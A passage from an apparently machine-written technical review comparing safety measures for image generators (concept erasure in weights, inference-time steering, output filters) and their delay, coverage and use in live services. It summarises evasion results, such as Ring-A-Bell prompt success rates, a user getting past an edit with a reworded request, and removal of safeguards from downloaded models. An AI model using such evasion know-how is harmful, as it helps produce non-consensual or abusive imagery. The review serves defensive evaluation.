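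PARSE uses the same matrix P for every prompt, so a developer can multiply it into W_V once and add no delay to later images. AdaVD can't do this because its factor δ differs from word to word. However, PARSE takes 10.7 minutes to prepare each concept on an H100, a newer data-centre processor, after a one-time indexing of the vocabulary that took 4.9 hours on several H100s.

The extra search made a large difference under attack. After AdaVD erased nudity, 70.42% of attempts with the Ring-A-Bell attack still produced it, compared with 2.70% after PARSE. With direct prompts, both methods still produced nudity about 2% of the time, so the difference would not have shown up in a test without attacks. PARSE also kept FID at 14.24, nearly the same as the original model's 14.23.

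The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's output as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable. SAeUron suppresses the features related to the target while each picture is generated. In *Concept Acupuncturist* (October 2026), Xiahou, Qin and colleagues proposed using the features to edit the weights instead.

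ConceptACP scores each autoencoder feature by how much larger its share of the activity is for prompts with the target concept than for other prompts. It multiplies the high-scoring features by a negative number and records the output that one cross-attention block would then have produced. It then trains that block to produce the corrected output directly, so the finished model runs without the autoencoder. Training took about 11 minutes for each concept.

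Churches may be hard to erase partly because the concept is spread over several features. Suppressing a single feature removed nudity from the example pictures, but suppressing any one of the five features most active for "church" did not remove the church. Xiahou and colleagues found that "church" and "parachute" were both spread over more features than "nudity" or "Van Gogh". "Church" and "parachute" were also the two classes on which ESD-u did worst in the original ten-class test.

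ConceptACP erased more than SAeUron on SDXL-Turbo, a fast generator that needs only one to four steps. When the generator used one step, a classifier found the target absent from 80.0% of pictures on average with ConceptACP, 43.7% with SAeUron and 17.8% with the unedited model. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAeUron did slightly better, with 97.4% against 95.4%, but its FID was 267, compared with 82 for ConceptACP. An FID that high suggests that SAeUron also ruined unrelated pictures. The comparison that Dai and colleagues reproduce from UnlearnCanvas gives SAeUron an FID of 62, so the settings Xiahou and colleagues used may not have suited it.

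### Concept Corrector: checking the half-finished picture

Methods based on the prompt all depend on recognising the target in words. Meng and colleagues look for it in the picture instead. A half-finished picture is too noisy to recognise, but the network's noise prediction gives an estimate of how it will turn out:

z_final = (z − σ · ε̃) / a

where a and σ are the amounts of picture and noise in z at that step. If z is 1.1, the predicted noise is 0.5, a is 0.8 and σ is 0.6, the estimate is (1.1 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 1.0. The program decodes the estimates into a picture and asks a vision-language model which of the forbidden concepts it shows.

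Concept Corrector makes two such checks in a run of 50 steps, with 40 and 20 steps still to go. Nudity remained in 13.5% of pictures with only the first check, 40.0% with only the second, and 4.0% with both. The second check alone did worse because too few steps remained to correct the picture. Checking at the very start was almost useless because nothing was visible yet.

If a check finds the target, the program changes the cross-attention for the remaining steps to

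(1 − M) · Attention(Q, K, V) + M · softmax(τ · QK_nᵀ / √d) · V_n

K_n and V_n are the keys and values of an anchor chosen by the developer, such as "Covered from neck to toe in clothing" for nudity. After the first check, M is 1 where the picture responds more strongly than average to the target's name and 0 elsewhere, so the rest of the picture still follows the user's prompt. After the second check, M is 1 everywhere, because little time remains and a painter's style covers the whole picture. The factor τ, which is below 1 for most of the process, stops the anchor's start-of-text marker from taking nearly all the attention.

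Ordinary steering with negative guidance can't replace this correction. When Meng and colleagues kept the two checks but used negative guidance after a detection, 48.5% of pictures still showed nudity, because the body was already in the picture by then and steering alone did not remove it.

The table gives the percentage of Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures that still showed each target when all six were suppressed together. At inference time, SAFREE removes the targets' directions from the encoded prompt and adjusts the picture during denoising.

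| Method | Nudity | Shock | Bird | Couch | Van Gogh | Monet | CLIP score, other captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.5 | 95.0 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 31.73 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 3.5 | 42.0 | 64.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 45.5 | 28.91 |
| SAFREE | 14.0 | 43.5 | 73.5 | 58.5 | 30.5 | 31.0 | 30.89 |
| Concept Corrector | 4.0 | 37.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 30.81 |

Concept Corrector is the only one of the three that dealt with objects as well as nudity and styles. Shocking content remained in more than a third of pictures, perhaps because "shock" covers many things.

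The method changes a picture only when it detects a target, so its CLIP score for other captions should not have fallen. Some detections must have been false alarms, or correct detections of objects that were not in the caption, such as a couch in a living room.

The vision-language model makes the method slow. On an A100, each picture took 3.52 seconds to generate and another 4.96 to check, or 8.48 seconds in total. Meng and colleagues describe their method as 10.9% faster than Safe Latent Diffusion in generation time, but it takes more than twice as long as Safe Latent Diffusion when the checks are included.

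Replacing the vision-language model with a small detector for each kind of concept reduced checking time to 0.70 seconds and total time to 4.26 seconds. Erasure remained about as good, and shocking content fell to 24.5%. However, the same detectors also judged the final pictures, which gave this version an advantage in the test. Developers also need a working detector for every new concept, whereas the vision-language model needs only a name and an anchor.

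### Checking the finished picture

A classifier run on the finished image checks what the user would receive, however harmless the prompt was. The filter released with Stable Diffusion compares each image with a fixed list of sensitive concepts, while other filters use a classifier trained on categories of harmful images. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* notes that a fixed list can catch only the concepts on it, and that a trained classifier is limited by its training data.

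Such a filter doesn't change the pictures it lets through, so it interferes with harmless ones only when it raises a false alarm. Wang and colleagues found that NudeNet could mistake a circle with a dot in it for a breast, or an open mouth for genitals. A user whose picture triggers a false alarm gets no picture, whereas Concept Corrector would at least return an altered one.

Concept Corrector's checking times give a rough idea of the added delay. Assuming both checks ran on every picture, each took about 0.35 seconds with small detectors and 2.5 seconds with the vision-language model. A check on the finished picture should take about as long, but if it blocks the picture, the service has also wasted the full generation time.

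### What the added delay depends on

The measurements come from different models and processors, so the fairest comparison is between times with and without a safeguard in the same set-up. The SDXL-Turbo times are calculated from the percentages that Xiahou and colleagues report and their time of 0.685 seconds for the unprotected model.

| Method | Set-up | Seconds without | Seconds with | Preparation for each concept |
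|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Stable Diffusion 2.1, A100 | 2.81 | 3.95 | Name |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Stable Diffusion 1.4, A40 | 0.9 | 1.4 | Name |
| AdaVD | Stable Diffusion 1.4, A40 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Under a second |
| Concept Corrector, small detectors | Stable Diffusion 2.1, A100 | 2.81 | 4.26 | Detector and anchor |
| Concept Corrector, vision-language model | Stable Diffusion 2.1, A100 | 2.81 | 8.48 | Name and anchor |
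| SAFREE | Stable Diffusion 2.1, A100 | 2.81 | 14.30 | Name |
| SAFREE | SDXL-Turbo | 0.68 | 0.78 | Name |
| SAeUron | SDXL-Turbo | 0.68 | 1.19 | Selecting features |
| TraSCE | SDXL-Turbo | 0.68 | 1.55 | Name |

TraSCE, which steers each image by repeatedly measuring how close it is to the target concept, more than doubled generation time on SDXL-Turbo. SAFREE made generation five times slower on Stable Diffusion 2.1 but only 14% slower on SDXL-Turbo, probably because part of its work repeats at every denoising step and SDXL-Turbo uses far fewer steps.

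Fast generators also leave fewer chances to intervene. Concept Corrector still worked with ten steps, leaving nudity in 4.0% of pictures, but a generator that finishes in one step has no half-finished picture to check.

Xiahou and colleagues estimate that the three safeguards on SDXL-Turbo would cost between $110 and $960 per million pictures if an A100 costs $4 an hour. They consider this significant at scale, but even the highest figure is less than a tenth of a cent per picture, so the extra waiting time may matter more than the money for many services.

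### Leaving the safeguard out

Anyone who has the model files can leave out any safeguard that doesn't change the weights, just as they can leave out Stable Diffusion's original output filter. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in Concept Corrector. ConceptACP and PARSE avoid it because their corrections are in the weights.

Meng and colleagues reply that the weakness matters little for a commercial model that customers can't download. That is true as long as the company keeps its servers and files secure.

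Customers can still try to get around the safeguard with carefully chosen prompts. Prompts from the Ring-A-Bell attack produced nudity in 47% of attempts against SAFREE, 9% against Safe Latent Diffusion and 5% against Concept Corrector. When the target was a bird, the attack succeeded in 99%, 68% and 1% of attempts, respectively.

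## Whether edited weights can moderate a live service

Edited weights can be one layer of moderation in a live service, but they aren't enough on their own. They add no delay, and they stay in place when someone downloads the model. However, they apply the same rule to every user and keep no record of what people tried to make. A developer also has to retest the whole model after every change.

### What a moderator needs

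Whoever runs an image generator for the public needs six things from a safeguard:

- little added delay for each picture
- a short response time when something new has to be blocked
- judgement that depends on the context and the user
- coverage of requests that never name the forbidden thing, including uploaded pictures
- a record of what it blocked
- a way to notice and correct mistakes

The third requirement is hard to meet because the rules differ between platforms and countries. In *Moderator*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared 153 problematic prompts with social media guidelines and several countries' laws, and found 24 kinds of content that a service might have to moderate. Facebook, for example, bans most pictures of nude adults but allows some that concern breastfeeding, health or protest. China bans content that threatens national unity, while the United States and Britain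 have no similar rule.

Moderator enforces such rules by editing a model's weights. An administrator writes a policy, for example to remove pictures of the actor Tom Hanks advertising McDonald's. The original model then generates 120 pictures of that scene, and Moderator fine-tunes a copy of the model on them. The difference between the copy's weights and the original's is called a task vector. Subtracting it from the original weights makes the model less likely to generate the scene, and adding it makes the scene more likely.

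Subtracting this vector alone would also damage ordinary pictures of Tom Hanks. Moderator therefore calculates three task vectors, τ_A for Tom Hanks, τ_B for advertising McDonald's and τ_AB for the two together. The new weights are

θ_new = θ + s · (τ_A + τ_B − τ_AB)

where θ stands for the original weights and s for the strength, normally 1. Suppose τ_AB were exactly τ_A + τ_B + x, where x is whatever belongs only to the combination. The formula would then give θ − x, and the model would lose the advertisement but keep both the actor and the restaurant. Real task vectors won't add up so neatly, but in the example pictures the edited model still draws Tom Hanks normally.

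Some combinations of concepts are harmful even though each concept is harmless on its own. Xie and colleagues give the example of "boys" and "beer". A rule about the combination makes sense, but removing either concept from the model would be absurd.

### The same weights for every user

Moderator can forbid a particular scene, but it cannot make exceptions. An early version of its policy language had an "unless" clause that let an administrator ban pictures of internal organs except in a medical setting. Wang and colleagues dropped the clause because policies that both allowed and forbade things easily conflicted.

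Exceptions for particular users are harder still, because a model's weights contain no information about who is using it. If medical illustrators may generate nudity but schoolchildren may not, the service needs two edited models or another kind of safeguard. Two models are practical when each group has its own device, and Wang and colleagues suggest that parents could set the policies on a child's phone. In a shared service, every extra set of rules takes more memory. A full copy of Flux, with 12 billion weights at two bytes each, takes 24 GB.

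A filter can apply different rules depending on the user's age, country or account type. Most inference-time methods could do the same, since the service can switch them on or off for each request.

### Requests that never name the target

A growing share of image tools edit pictures that users upload. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the watchdog group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) measured what people ask such tools to do. They put their own image-editing demos on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and logged the requests for a week. The demos never produced a picture and only returned an error message.

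Of the 1,081 different requests, 73% were sexual. Among those, 83% (about 61% of all requests) were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. Only 3.6% concerned recognisable people. The percentages are approximate because a vision-language model sorted the requests and the researchers checked only a subset by hand. People who try free demos may differ from the customers of a paid service.

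Erasing names would do almost nothing about these requests. Removing 100 celebrities from a model protects none of the ordinary people in the pictures, because the model never learned their names. Even a celebrity's face comes from the uploaded photograph, so the model doesn't need to have learned what the celebrity looks like. The edit would have to remove the model's ability to undress anyone.

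Such an edit would probably have to change more than the cross-attention layers, which connect the text prompt to the image, because the prompt may not mention the unwanted content. ESD-u removed more accidental nudity than ESD-x for the same reason. But I2P, Imagenette and most other erasure tests start from text prompts, so they are weak evidence about uploaded pictures.

Word filters would also work poorly, since the requests came in 33 languages and many described a pose or an action without an obvious keyword. A check on the finished picture works whatever the user typed or uploaded. It can detect nudity but not whether the person pictured consented, so a service that allows some nudity would need further information.

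### Records and corrections

When a filter blocks a request, the service can store the account, the prompt and the rule that applied. An edited model produces a different picture without flagging the request. In the log that Bouchaud and Semenzin collected, 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor, or about 50 in a week. A service that relied only on edited weights would have sent those users altered pictures without detecting what they had asked for.

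The service could store all prompts and search them for forbidden requests, but it would then be running a prompt filter as well. Moderator's policies include a reason, such as "political propaganda", which records why a rule exists but not which pictures it changed.

Mistakes are also harder to notice in an edited model. A user can complain when a harmless request is refused, but a user who asks for a tiger and gets a poor image may just think the generator is bad at tigers.

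Tests can miss such mistakes too. Wang and colleagues asked 14 people to act as administrators and gave them 10 harmful and 10 harmless test prompts for each policy. To stop pictures of Einstein making a rude gesture, one participant replaced Einstein with "a bear". The edited model passed all 20 tests but later drew other people as bears. Replacing Einstein with "a different person" worked better.

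Amara and colleagues also found that erasing a concept damaged others that should have survived. They had a language model write questions about each prompt and answer them from the picture. For the concepts that should have survived, the original model's pictures scored 77.6% of the maximum. This fell to 74.3% with UCE, 68.6% with AdvUnlearn and 67.9% with MACE. Erasing an artist did far more damage to the styles of similar artists. CLIP recognised those styles in 69.0% of the original model's pictures, 61.0% after UCE and only 22.8% after Receler.

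The table compares the three kinds of safeguard. Its last row matters only when the developer publishes the model.

| Requirement | Edited weights | Inference-time methods | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added delay | None for edits that only replace existing weights | Generation takes about 1.1 to 5 times as long | One check per prompt or picture |
| Response time | Seconds to hours for the edit, plus testing and rollout | Minutes to add a name, plus testing | Minutes for a word rule, longer for a new image detector |
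| Context and user | Can target combinations, but the same for all users | Can vary by request | Can use age, country or account |
| Targets nobody names | Depends on the layers edited, with little testing on uploads | Methods that read the prompt miss many, methods that check the picture miss fewer | Prompt filters miss many, output checks miss fewer |
| Record | None | Only if the method detects the target | Yes |
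| Correcting mistakes | Hard to notice, and needs new or older weights | Change a setting | Change a rule |
| Published model files | Stays in the files, but further training can undo it | Users can leave it out | Users can leave it out |

Weight-editing methods such as Receler and SPM don't get the full benefit in the first row because they leave small extra modules in the model. Xie and colleagues note that such modules are easy to remove but often slow generation.

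### A character reported at noon

Suppose a studio reports at noon that a service draws its cartoon character on request, and the service decides to block the character. The service runs one model, already has a suitable retain set, and can spare one processor that makes a picture every two seconds. To block the character by editing weights, its staff would have to do the following:

1. Write down the character's names and choose an anchor. The participants in the Moderator study spent 2.11 minutes on average writing a policy. A language model can suggest other names and descriptions, as it does in Moderator.
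2. Calculate the edit. This takes about four seconds with SPEED and 53 minutes with ESD.
3. Test the edited model. A set of 800 pictures can cover the character, its other names and its lookalikes, and 1,000 more can cover everyday scenes. Together they take an hour.
4. Copy the new weights to every server and load them. Sending 24 GB over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 20 seconds. A careful operator would switch a few servers first and watch for faults, so the example allows 15 minutes.
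5. Generate 100 pictures with the live service to confirm that the character has gone. This takes about three minutes.

Published timings cover the edit but not the rollout, so the 15 minutes are assumed. For a word rule, the example assumes five minutes to test how many harmless stored prompts the rule would block, two minutes to send it to the servers and one minute to check it. The table shows when each step would end.

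| Step | Word rule | SPEED | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the rule or list the concepts | 12:02 | 12:02 | 12:02 |
| Calculate the edit | – | 12:02 | 12:55 |
| Test | 12:07 | 13:02 | 13:55 |
| Roll out | 12:09 | 13:17 | 14:10 |
| Check the live service | 12:10 | 13:20 | 14:13 |

SPEED's calculation takes only four seconds of the 80 minutes, so a faster edit would make no practical difference. Using more processors for testing would shorten the process. With 100 processors, SPEED would finish at about 12:21 and ESD at about 13:14. The short test could still miss a rare failure, and the full set of tests would run until the next morning on one processor.

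The first attempt may also fail. Participants in the Moderator study needed 2.29 versions of a policy on average before it passed the tests. A second attempt would add about an hour with SPEED and nearly two hours with ESD.

Moderator's edits are slower than SPEED's but faster than ESD's. On a V100, an older data-centre processor, they took up to 16 minutes for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and up to 30 minutes for SDXL. Wang and colleagues list real-time moderation as future work. Moderator recalculates its task vectors each time because each is as large as the model. If developers could compress and store the vectors, the system could combine stored policies much faster, though a new character would still need a new vector.

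An inference-time method would be ready sooner than SPEED because the service would just send a name to its servers. The service would still need to generate test pictures, since the method changes the pictures users get.

Even Gandikota and colleagues call filters and guidance "efficient to test and deploy". A word rule needs no test pictures, and a mistake in it affects only the prompts that match it, but users can evade it by describing the character without naming it. A vision-language model that checks finished pictures would catch more of those cases. It needs only a description of the character, but it would delay every picture by two or three seconds.

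It would make sense to add the rule at 12:10 first and then decide whether an edit is worth the trouble. If the character is newer than the model's training data, the model has probably never learned its name, so there may be nothing to erase. The same is true of most private individuals.

### The case for and against deployment

The best argument for edited weights is that a service only has to edit and test them once. A small detector takes about 0.35 seconds to check a finished picture, so a service that makes a million pictures a day would use about 97 GPU-hours a day on checks. The full tests after an edit take about 22 GPU-hours. If the edit made the checks unnecessary, then within six hours the service would have saved more GPU time than the tests used.

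Edited weights would have to block the erased concept very reliably to replace a detector in a live service. Even rare failures add up at a million images a day, so the operator would probably want to keep the detector.

Li and colleagues argue that SPEED's fast calculation gives it the potential for "instant erasure of massive concepts" in the real world. The calculation is almost instant, but as the noon example shows, it accounts for little of the response time. A service that runs several models would also have to edit and test each one. Li and colleagues show SPEED removing Snoopy and Van Gogh's style from two other generators, DreamShaper and RealisticVision, but they give only example pictures.

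Moderator provides some evidence that editing a model can stop users from generating forbidden content. Wang and colleagues asked 32 people to get such content out of an edited SDXL model, with 15 attempts for each task. They report that 65% failed and the others needed 8.3 times as many attempts as with the original model. One participant got a picture of a cat by asking for a "Cute Small Tiger". Because about a third of the participants got past the safeguard, a service with thousands of determined users could not rely on it, but it would deter casual misuse.

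Moderator also stopped more of 200 deliberately evasive prompts than four filters did. But this comparison favours edited models, because Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the edited model's picture closely matched the original model's. An edit that changed the picture but left the harmful content in it would have counted as a defence. They write that Moderator "complements rather than supersedes" filters.

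Amara and colleagues judge edited models more harshly, as "not yet ready for deployment", mainly because erasure damages related concepts. Their evidence is strong for the five older methods they tested on Stable Diffusion, but they didn't test SPEED, so it's unclear whether their conclusion applies to it. SPEED addresses this kind of damage by strictly protecting a list of retained concepts. It hasn't yet been tested on EraseBench, which would show how well it protects lookalikes that aren't on the list.

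Dai and colleagues object that editing weights requires retraining for each new target and leaves the developer with another version of the model to store. An inference-time method can use one unchanged model for many targets. The retraining objection applies to ESD but hardly to closed-form edits such as UCE and SPEED. All of these edits, however, produce a new version of the model that the developer has to test and distribute, no matter how quickly the weights were calculated.

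The alternative Dai and colleagues propose works out from the prompt what to remove, so it fails to erase a concept whenever it misreads the prompt. It also preserved related concepts poorly on the SEE benchmark. They make a good case against using weight edits for a list that changes every day, but not for replacing them everywhere.

Whether to moderate a service with edited weights should probably depend on how often the list of banned content changes. A ban on sexual pictures of children will never expire or need an exception, so a developer can spend weeks on an edit and test it thoroughly, whereas a list of reported characters may change several times a day. Xie and colleagues similarly write that fixed edits lack the flexibility for continual updates, and they recommend combining safeguards at several points in the model.

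### When anyone can download the model

The argument for editing weights is stronger when a developer publishes them. Gandikota and colleagues argued in 2023 that users could easily get around filters and guidance, while ESD removed the concept from the model itself, "making it safe to distribute its weights". Li and colleagues likewise call methods that leave the weights unchanged "fragile in open-source settings".

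Many public demos of image generators have no safety filter to switch off, because their developers never added one. On 25 June 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most popular Hugging Face Spaces (demos that run in a web browser) for each of 14 kinds of task. They used a language model to read the source code of the Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked their output, mostly with the safety filter made for Stable Diffusion, and none checked prompts or uploaded images.

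The audit looked only at code written by the demos' creators, so it could have missed safeguards built into the models. Bouchaud and Semenzin also tested the models behind the top image-editing Spaces. They uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person and asked each model, in one plain sentence, to undress the person. Seven of the nine models did so.

This shows how much open models need protection in their weights, but not how well concept erasure would provide it. Bouchaud and Semenzin don't say whether the developers of any of the nine models that complied had tried to suppress nudity, or why the other two didn't comply.

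The claim that erased weights are safe to distribute has held up less well than the criticism of filters. Xie and colleagues report in their survey that later studies recovered supposedly erased concepts from edited models. An edit still makes misuse harder for people who only know how to use a finished demo, and there seem to be many of them, judging by the Hugging Face log.

Hugging Face, which hosts the models, could also test demos automatically and remove those that break its rules, which already forbid sexual content made without explicit consent. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) project page, in an update of 5 August, describes a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space (a demo hosted on Hugging Face) can produce intimate pictures of a person without their consent. Removing a demo would not affect copies of its model that people had already downloaded.

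The findings quickly drew political attention. On 30 July, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published a letter to Hugging Face questioning what the company was doing to protect women and children. In France, High Commissioner for Children Sarah El Haïry referred the matter to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom, according to Loupia's (2026) *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*.

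### What providers disclose

OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, the company behind Flux, describe rather different safeguards, largely in line with how they distribute their models.

OpenAI runs its image models on its own servers and uses classifiers to screen requests and images. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April 2026, it lists one set of classifiers for text requests, another for uploaded pictures, and a check of the finished picture before the user sees it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September, the newer version builds on the same foundations with added safeguards, and the company also filters its training data. By early December, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed a card for version 2.6.

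These layers meet most of the requirements in the table. They cover uploaded pictures and can produce a record, and OpenAI can change a classifier without changing the generator. They also delay every request, which OpenAI evidently considers acceptable.

Black Forest Labs, which publishes the weights of some of its models, does something close to concept erasure. In February, Black Forest Labs (2026) described several rounds of targeted fine-tuning, "suppressing certain concepts in the trained model", to prevent sexual pictures of children and intimate pictures of people who haven't consented. According to the model card for *FLUX.2 dev*, which anyone can download, that model received the same treatment, covering uploaded pictures as well as text prompts.

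Black Forest Labs doesn't say whether it uses ESD, another published method or one of its own. Unlike the noon example, its fine-tuning suppresses a few permanent concepts before release, with time for several rounds. The company doesn't present this as a way to respond to daily reports. It also filters its training data beforehand. The training data for FLUX 3, a newer model, again includes safety-filtered pictures, according to a summary Black Forest Labs (2026) published in August.

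Two companies that offer Flux models don't treat the edited weights as sufficient, and neither relies on changing weights to keep up with new reports. NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b* page tells users of a smaller FLUX.2 model to add content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls. Two companies are too few to show what the whole industry does.

### Deadlines in law

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 sets the best-known deadline in this area, which applies to published pictures, not model weights. Platforms that host users' content must remove an intimate picture published without consent, including an AI-generated one, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They have had to offer a process for such requests since May 2026.

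Editing a generator would not satisfy this duty, because the published picture would still be online. A platform can comply by deleting the picture, without changing any model. Every timeline in the noon example fits easily within 48 hours, but the law doesn't require a service to finish any of them by then.

European rules come closer to regulating the generator itself. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems designed to make intimate pictures without consent. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. It was due to apply from 2 December 2026, but the Council of the EU had not yet formally adopted it when they wrote in July. The ban requires safeguards from the start but sets no deadline for blocking a newly reported person. Suppressing nudity in the weights before release could be one such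 safeguard, particularly for a developer who can't control the demos other people build.
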